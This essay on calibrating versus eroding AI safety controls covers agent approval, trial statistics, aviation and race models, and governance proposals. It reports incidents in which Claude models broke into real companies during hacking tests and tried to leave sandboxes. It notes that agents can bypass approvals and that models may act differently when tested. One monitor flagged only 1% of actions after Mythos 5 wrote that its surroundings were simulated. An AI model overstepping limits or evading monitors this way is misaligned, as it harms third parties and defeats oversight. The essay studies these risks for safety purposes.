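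Developers also offer automatic approval. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use its coding tool, Codex, to stop giving agents full access and turn on auto-review. Auto-review assesses actions that need extra permissions before the agent takes them, and can block those with a significant risk of destructive behaviour. OpenAI recommends further human oversight for risky work. It doesn't report in its announcement how many dangerous actions auto-review misses, so customers can't use the announcement to calculate how much protection they would lose by relying on auto-review alone.

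An agent may also act without waiting for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that in tests its September model could sometimes bypass both approvals and automatic checks. An approval rule is therefore more reliable if the agent lacks the permissions to act until someone approves. If a company only instructs the agent to ask first, the rule depends on the agent obeying it.

### Evidence from software teams

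Software companies have long required people to approve changes, so their experience offers some evidence of approval's effects. In older surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, approval by someone outside the team, such as a senior manager or a committee, was associated with slower delivery but not with fewer failed changes. This is only a correlation, and companies with fragile systems may both require more approvals and have more failures. The surveys also covered ordinary software failures, so they don't show whether outside approval would prevent a rare catastrophe. Still, they give companies a reason to check whether an approval step catches anything before extending it to every action an agent takes.

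AI has increased the amount of work waiting for approval. *Writing code vs. shipping code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan, reporting the results in September, added that downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the top of that range, each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. Slow human review could explain part of the gap between coding and releases, but so could testing, planning or code that nobody needed. The gap therefore doesn't show how much time a company would save by requiring fewer approvals.

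*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at review in a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant merged *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

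The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with experience. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed. With the strictest statistical controls for other changes over time, they estimated that AI had increased output to 1.5 times its earlier level. But developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for AI tools without usage limits, so its gains are closer to an upper bound than an average.

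Reviewers could not keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and within months of the announcement, automatic review covered more pull requests than human review did. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment, and a reviewer who approves everything this way may add little protection. The company thus moved towards automatic approval because of the volume of work, rather than to reserve careful human review for the riskiest changes.

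Despite this, the company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of accepted changes. This is encouraging for selective review, but it isn't strong evidence that lighter review was safe. These figures count only faults that someone has noticed, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The share of changes written by AI rose fastest after November 2025, a few months before the data ended, which left little time to find faults in those changes. He and his colleagues also had no comparable group of changes that still got full human review, so they couldn't measure what the missing reviews would have caught.

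*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The review rate for those with traces was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people may have caused it.

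The paper calls some contributors "fleet operators", apparently because they run many agents at once. Their human review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. People who already worked with little review may have been the most willing to adopt agents, so the figures don't prove that agents caused all of the decline. They also don't show whether the unreviewed changes were the harmless ones.

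*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% of the developers it surveyed used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved their attention, and 13% used it to decide which pull requests did. The survey found only correlations between AI use and difficulties with review, although interviews suggested that a growing number of pull requests led people to adopt AI review. Using AI to sort changes costs little, but if similar models write a change and judge its risk, both may overlook the same fault, and the change may never reach a human reviewer.

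## How to tell whether a relaxed control is still safe

Relaxing a control is calibration if the remaining protection keeps the danger within an acceptable limit, and erosion if it doesn't. The two can look the same for years, because serious accidents are rare. An organisation can tell them apart if it meets four conditions:

- It decides how much risk it will accept before it relaxes the control.
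- It has evidence that the relaxed control keeps the risk within that limit.
- It continues to measure the risk afterwards.
- The stricter rule returns automatically if the risk exceeds the limit or the measurements stop.

Suppose a company wants its AI agents to publish software updates without human approval, and decides to accept at most one harmful update in 10,000. It keeps the approvals for a trial period and counts how many harmful updates the reviewers find. If the number is low enough, it drops the approvals, but employees still check a random sample of updates. If they find too many harmful ones, the publishing system requires approval again.

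If the company had not chosen a limit, a manager who saw three harmful updates in 10,000 could decide that three was fine. Approvals have to return automatically because otherwise the same manager would have to choose to slow the company down, under the competitive pressure that led it to drop approvals in the first place. A policy that lets a developer relax its controls to match less careful rivals sets no fixed limit.

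### How many clean trials are enough?

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the company can claim only that fewer than 1 in 100 updates are harmful. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean trials.

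The company can allow one failure in the test, but it then needs more trials to support the same claim. The control also needs to be much safer than the limit, or it will probably fail the test by bad luck.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
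| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |

A company that fails the test may be tempted to run it again. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test with 30,000 trials has a 5% chance of a clean result, but ten such tests have a 40% chance of at least one. So the company should also decide beforehand how many trials it will run, and report all of them.

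A low failure rate can still mean a lot of harm. A model that does a million tasks a day would cause 100 failures a day at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Limiting the expected harm per year is better, and it also prevents a developer from offsetting a safety gain by having the model do more tasks.

### What Anthropic found in 141,006 runs

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, affecting three organisations in total.

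In each test, Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped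 once it concluded the target was real.

The intrusion rate depends on how many runs had a working internet connection, which Anthropic doesn't say. It counted all 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six intrusions in that many runs is about 1 in 23,500, with a 95% upper bound of roughly 1 in 11,900, which would pass a test for a rate below 1 in 10,000. But a model without a connection can't break into a real company, however reckless it is. If only 600 runs had a connection, the rate among those runs would have been 1 in 100.

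The search had also missed some intrusions. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems. Anthropic had overlooked a set of runs with internet access and found them only while collecting material for METR. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as severe.

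If reviewers detect only a share d of the failures, a clean record over n trials supports an upper bound of 3/(n × d) on the failure rate. If they detect half, the company in the earlier example would need 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. For AI systems, d can be much lower. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor, itself an AI model, to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%.

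Anthropic deliberately relaxed a control for these tests by running the models without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure what they could do. This was safe only if the machines were isolated, but nobody had checked every path to the internet or monitored the runs in real time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it first found suspicious runs, about six months after the earliest incident. It has since added monitors that automatically halt a test or training run when a model probes its isolation or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

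In another case, Anthropic had far more traffic but even less information about it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's weapons classifiers did not run on conversations with its outside raters from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Because the system wasn't recording failures, the 3/n rule can't give a meaningful bound on how often they occurred. Treating the 133 million exchanges as trials without a recorded failure would give a bound of 1 in 44 million.

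### Why even a very large test can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, but developers often run the same scenario many times. To measure how readily its models explained away inconvenient evidence, for example, Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times each. If a model fails in one run of a scenario, it is more likely to fail in the others, so 60 runs contain less information than 60 different scenarios would. A standard correction is

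effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose a developer gets 30,000 clean runs from 300 scenarios, with 100 runs each. At a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 2,750 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 920. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1 in 200.

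Agents can also influence each other. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* mentions that about 700 of OpenAI's agents acted as a coordinated swarm in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that tested 700 agents separately would learn little about the risk that they would all misbehave at once.

A model's good record also applies only to that model. Anthropic tested several models in two simulations based on the incidents. In one, the only way to finish a hacking exercise was to attack something outside its permitted scope. In the other, the models could not complete ordinary coding tasks without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

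| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anyone who approved a relaxed control based on Opus 4.8 would have greatly underestimated the danger of Mythos 5. The percentages are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 may still sometimes try to leave a sandbox despite its 0% result, since even 150 clean runs, the number Anthropic used for the hacking exercise, would only show that the rate is below 2%.

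*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests. If it recognises 95% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, only 1,500 of 30,000 clean trials count as evidence, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 500.

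Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in a simulated hacking run, it had written that the whole environment was simulated (76% of these runs) or that the people it dealt with were bots or actors (24%). It was right, so the test may exaggerate the harm it would do to real people. But during the real incident, Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but usually went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is better or worse than test behaviour.

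Repeating a test doesn't help if it leaves out the dangerous situation. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Its pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this severe.

### When a test finds no significant difference

While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic used some early training tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits. In one kind of task, a legitimate obstacle prevented the model from succeeding, and the model earned a reward only for accepting this. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without. The version without them did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

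Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It had worried that the tasks made the model lazy, but no longer thinks they were particularly responsible. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a larger set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

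A small test can make a loss of safety look like a justified adjustment. Suppose dropping a safeguard raises the true rate of harmful behaviour from 20% to 30%. With 150 runs of each version, a standard test would still find no significant difference about half the time. The developer should therefore check whether the data rule out an unacceptable increase, and keep the safeguard if they don't.

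A developer that wants to release a model has a stake in how its staff answer that question, so there is reason to involve outsiders, though their checks are limited to the information they can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For its investigation of the four incidents, METR has an agreement that gives it access to the transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it.

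### Two-engine aircraft over oceans

Aviation regulators have relaxed a safety rule in measured steps. US airlines could not fly two-engine aircraft more than 60 minutes from an airport without special permission. According to a 2003 proposal by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the rule was based on the premise that these aircraft were less safe than those with three or four engines, particularly over very long distances. In the 1980s, much more reliable engines undermined this premise, and airlines wanted to take advantage of them.

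Under the extended operations (ETOPS) rules, an aircraft could gradually qualify to fly further from an airport. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, a notice about the Boeing 777, says that approval to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport normally required 250,000 hours of engine use across the world fleet. For the same approval, the FAA normally limits in-flight engine shutdowns to 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours, averaged over the previous 12 months. If the rate is above 0.02, the manufacturer must list the repairs and other changes that would bring it to 0.02. Defense Daily reported that two-engine aircraft came to fly routinely up to 180 minutes from an airport, and that the 777 had selective approval for 207 minutes.

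In 250,000 hours, a rate of 0.05 means about 12 shutdowns and a rate of 0.02 means 5, enough for a rough estimate. Regulators couldn't have measured the rate of the disaster itself, losing both engines, in this way. If engines fail independently at a rate of 0.02, an eight-hour flight with 16 engine hours has a 0.032% chance of losing one engine. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is 0.006%. Multiplying these chances gives about one double failure in 50 million flights.

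Bad fuel or a mechanic's repeated mistake could stop both engines, so the true risk is higher than the calculated risk. US rules therefore restrict having one mechanic work on the same system in both engines during one visit. AI developers could similarly count attempts to leave a sandbox, which are much more common than disasters. But they know far less about how often such an attempt would lead to a disaster.

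The FAA is also stricter about new designs than a developer that relies on an earlier model's record. Experience with another aircraft may count towards approval, but a significant portion must come from the aircraft being approved. The FAA made an exception to its emphasis on airline service when it approved the 777 for 180 minutes before passengers flew on it. Boeing had to make up for the missing experience with design requirements and extensive testing.

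After approval, manufacturers must keep monitoring the engines. The FAA requires them to help keep the world fleet's shutdown rate at or below 0.02 for aircraft approved for 180 minutes. An airline whose own rate rises above a set level must look for the causes and report to the FAA, but it doesn't automatically return to the 60-minute limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA also relaxed its own checks by letting employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated much of this work to Boeing while the company was competing with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

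In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In its 2020 final report, the US House transportation committee criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers were unaware of the change.

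The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of responding employees who did delegated work said they felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency had warned pilots and told them how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

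| Condition | ETOPS | Certification of the 737 MAX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit set beforehand | Met, with a maximum shutdown rate for each step | Met for the aircraft's design, but not for the quality of the delegated work |
| Evidence | Met, mainly from hours in service | Not met, because Boeing relied on a doubtful assumption about pilots |
| Continued monitoring | Met | Partly met, since the FAA recognised the danger after the first crash |
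| Automatic return | Partly met, through compulsory investigations | Not met |

Companies had commercial reasons to want looser rules in both cases, so a competitive motive doesn't by itself show that a change is unsafe. Nor does the MAX show that delegation always fails, since the FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer. But delegation made it easier for Boeing to change a dangerous system without a new FAA review. AI developers that test their own models can make the same mistake if they change a model after its safety test.

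### How organisations drift towards danger

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), explained how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone deciding to make it so. He pictured it working within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, while staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the organisation towards the third boundary.

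Managers and staff see the savings from relaxing a control immediately, but often can't see how close they are to an accident. Suppose a team reviews every action its agents take, then cuts the share it reviews by a fifth each quarter because nothing has gone wrong. After two years it reviews only 17%, though no single cut looked drastic. If the team compares each new rate only with the previous quarter's, it will never notice the full change. It has to compare the risk with a fixed limit instead.

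Rasmussen pointed out that extra layers of protection can hide the drift, because breaking one usually has no visible effect. Each group then takes a shortcut that is harmless as long as the other layers work. Anthropic's hacking tests fit this description fairly well. Testing without classifiers would have been much less dangerous on isolated machines, and someone watching the runs live could have noticed the open connection.

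We can't use this account to judge how close any particular AI company is to an accident, because almost any organisation under pressure fits it, including many that never have one. People also bypass or ignore controls that interrupt them too often, so the account doesn't justify making every control as strict as possible. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned that between 85% and 99% of alarms from medical devices required no action. Staff became used to the alarms and turned them down, switched them off or stopped responding. Over three and a half years, the commission had received reports of 80 deaths linked to alarms.

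A looser control can protect people better if employees bypass it less often. Suppose a strict filter blocks 99% of dangerous actions, but employees turn it off for a fifth of their work because it blocks so many harmless ones. It stops about 79% overall. If a looser filter blocks 95% and employees turn it off for only 2% of their work, it stops about 93%. A company that uses this argument should measure how often people bypass the strict version, because otherwise it can describe any inconvenient control as counterproductive.

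Anthropic, for example, doesn't use its classifiers for hacking requests in hacking tests because they flag so much of the activity. It later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its new monitors have a narrower purpose, so testers can leave them on. Anthropic says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after learning about the incidents, so we don't yet know how well they would catch a different kind of escape.

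## Agreements and laws that bind every developer

In the invented example of an eight-week lead, the careful developer keeps both its lead and its three-week safety test if a law makes its rival run the same test. Testing costs as much as before, and customers wait longer for both products, but neither company can gain on the other by skipping the test.

A shared rule works only if it burdens every competitor about equally. If the law only required both companies to describe their tests in public, the rival could comply by truthfully describing tests that took an afternoon, while the careful developer would still lose nearly three weeks per release.

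### When two firms would slow down without a law

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety research raises the highest safe level of capability at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing.

There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the safe level. If it exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow the further it goes above the level. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the safe level rises.

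A firm's profit at any moment is

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance equally. Suppose α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, with time measured in years. (These numbers are invented.) A firm's profit then grows at the following rates:

- If both firms race, 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% a year.
- If both pace, half of that, or 10% a year.
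- If the leader paces while the firm behind it races, the leader's profit changes by (0.5 × 0.6) − 0.4 = −10% a year.

If both firms pace, each therefore loses 10 percentage points of growth a year, while a leader that paces alone loses 30. In return, the firms avoid the risk of disaster. If that risk is constant above the safe level, these two losses are the boundaries between the model's three cases. An outcome is stable here if neither firm would gain by changing course alone.

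| Risk of disaster above the safe level | General condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10% a year | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is stable, and permanent pacing isn't |
| 10% to 30% a year | Between the two boundaries | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above 30% a year | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable, and permanent racing isn't |

If the risk grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard," the constant risk that would make racing equally attractive.

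When the risk is low, the firms race because racing is more profitable for both. But they consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, which could harm everyone else far more. A law could therefore be most necessary when the risk is low, even though companies then have the least reason to ask for one.

At intermediate risk, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race. A firm that sees its rival pacing wants to pace too, so an agreement could work even with weak penalties, as long as each firm can see what the other is doing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is too pessimistic about this case, because it compares the companies' situation to a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

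Firms may also be too far above the safe level for pacing to start. In the model, the leader then keeps racing because waiting for safety research to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger the whole time. This is an argument for agreeing on a slowdown early.

The example also helps explain why racing can persist despite faster safety research. If the safe level rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, a racing firm moves ahead of it only a fifth as fast, so it gains less by racing but also runs less risk. If the risk increases in proportion to the gap, racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as racing. But if the risk jumped to a fixed level as soon as a firm passed the safe level, fast enough safety research would make permanent racing unstable.

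### Secret progress

Companies often can't see what a rival has built until the rival releases it. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a delay during which a new capability stays hidden and earns nothing. A company that breaks an agreement can then race for the whole delay before its rival responds.

In the example, a firm that secretly raced for a year would be half a unit of capability ahead of its rival. Even if the rival then raced as well, the cheating firm's profits would be about 22% higher than if both had raced from the start. If firms discount future profits at 25% a year, the formulas give these limits:

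| Risk of disaster above the safe level | Longest delay at which firms still pace |
| --- | --- |
| 11% a year | 4 months |
| 12% a year | 8 months |
| 15% a year | 20 months |
| 20% a year | 44 months |
| 30% a year or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the risk is only slightly higher than the cost of pacing. Mills reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models in-house than the ones they were selling, so the delay is a real problem for AI companies.

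Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could shorten the delay. But these evaluators can reassure a rival only if the company lets them report their findings. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative about the company's pace, which would limit how far a competitor could rely on METR's report.

Several of the model's assumptions are too optimistic. It has only two firms, but in reality a third could race while those two paced. Both firms also know exactly where the safe level is, whereas real developers disagree about it, so a company that thought it was pacing might look to its rival as if it were racing. Other assumptions are too pessimistic. The firms care only about profit, and they can't speed up safety research by spending more on it. Nobody has measured α, β or the risk for real companies, so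 we can't say which of the three cases applies to them.

### From a letter to the White House accord

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary. Each company could learn from the statement that senior people at its rivals were open to slowing down, although no company committed to doing so. That kind of information is useful in the middle case of the model.

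In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take the first step, but the other two require government action.

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

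- It monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

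The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reported the next day in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the agreement doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would comply. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text mentions that it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

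### Would the accord slow anyone down?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, concludes that it wouldn't, because the accord sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that is better than human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the share of computing power that all three use for capability research at the level that maximises their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%.

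Audits under the accord could still lead companies to do more safety work, but in the model even a large compulsory increase lowers the risk much less than the common rule does.

When one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. This is less encouraging than the finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a convincing commitment by one firm should slow its rivals. Gan finds that rivals' responses depend on how the market rewards the winner.

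Gan also estimates how much of the racing comes from competition for customers. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk rates added up over the whole journey) by 0.083, yet the companies don't delay. Impatience explains only 0.0025 of that 0.083. The explained part rises to 0.0075 because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The contest to be first explains the rest.

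This doesn't prove that the contest is the main cause of racing in the real industry, because Gan set the contest's strength so that the companies in the model would race at the speed he had assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule.

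The common rule would also be much stricter than "slowing down" suggests. In the model, companies' computing power doubles every six months, so halving the share used for capability research delays the end only from 18 months to about 22. By Gan's formula, delaying it to 69 months would require cutting that share from 50% to about 0.06%. Companies would keep serving customers and doing safety research, but capability research would almost stop. No company or government has proposed a limit like that.

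In theory, companies could reach the same slow pace without a rule by immediately publishing every discovery about capabilities. No company could then get ahead, and each would itself bear all the danger its research added. Gan points out that real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals could also use whatever they published.

### A limit on capability instead of speed

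On November 22 Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a common limit until they can better understand and monitor them. Developers would also agree on what they had to achieve before crossing that limit, such as finding a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits could follow. The proposal resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because capability may advance only when safety does.

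He suggested basing the limit partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(average logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token)

A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores that OpenAI disclosed. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, we can convert them into a typical probability for the correct token:

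| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began answering long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached, and OpenAI doesn't know what abilities to expect |

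Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear where. This is a good reason to set a limit before the next range. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't specify the first limit or when it would apply. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants companies to adopt.

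Perplexity would be hard to use as the only limit because it measures only the first stage of training, and companies can make a model much more capable afterwards. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help.

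Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code, so a common limit would need a common test. Outsiders would have to run it, because the limit would give companies a reason to understate their models' abilities, which they normally want to show off.

Publishing the scores was useful even without an agreement because it reduced the secrecy that makes pacing harder. It also gave competitors more information about OpenAI's unreleased models, which Pachocki acknowledged as a drawback. Altman supported the proposal and suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards companies had promised to develop under the White House accord.

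### What Amodei wants a law to require

The essay Amodei published on November 30 outlines a federal law for companies that build models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

- Companies must assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when they start to train it or use it internally. They must disclose serious incidents.
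- A government agency, or a third party it approves, must test and audit the models. The authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
- Companies must accept embedded evaluators.
- After a large advance in capability, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The agency could extend the wait.
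- A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security. Otherwise the authorities could stop the company from training or deploying it.

Unlike the accord, such a law would give someone outside the company the power to say no. It would also cover models used only inside the company, which rivals and the public can see least.

The 90-day waiting period delays a model even if it turns out to be safe, and unless the agency extends it, it ends even if nobody understands the model. A capability standard fits the danger better because it could hold back a dangerous model for years without delaying a safe one. However, it requires someone to measure both capability and safety, while the waiting period only requires counting days.

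Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He doesn't know how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, or that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google couldn't if they chose to. Careful companies would then be at some competitive disadvantage again, because they would spend months on an honest assessment while careless ones hired people who were good at filling in forms.

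| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would check | Status at the start of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter, July 28 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Request to the US government |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Admit evaluators and accept a pace governed with governments | Embedded evaluators | Voluntary first step by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord, September 29 | Maintain four layers of controls and audits | Each company's own auditor and board | Voluntary, with six signatories |
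| Pachocki's limits, November 22 | Stay below a capability limit until safety improves | Not specified | Proposal without a number or date |
| Amodei's second essay, November 30 | Follow the five principles | Government agency or approved third parties | Outline for a law |

### Existing laws

Congress had not passed a law of this kind when Amodei published his outline. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the same week, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Amodei argued at the time that the order should go further and require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

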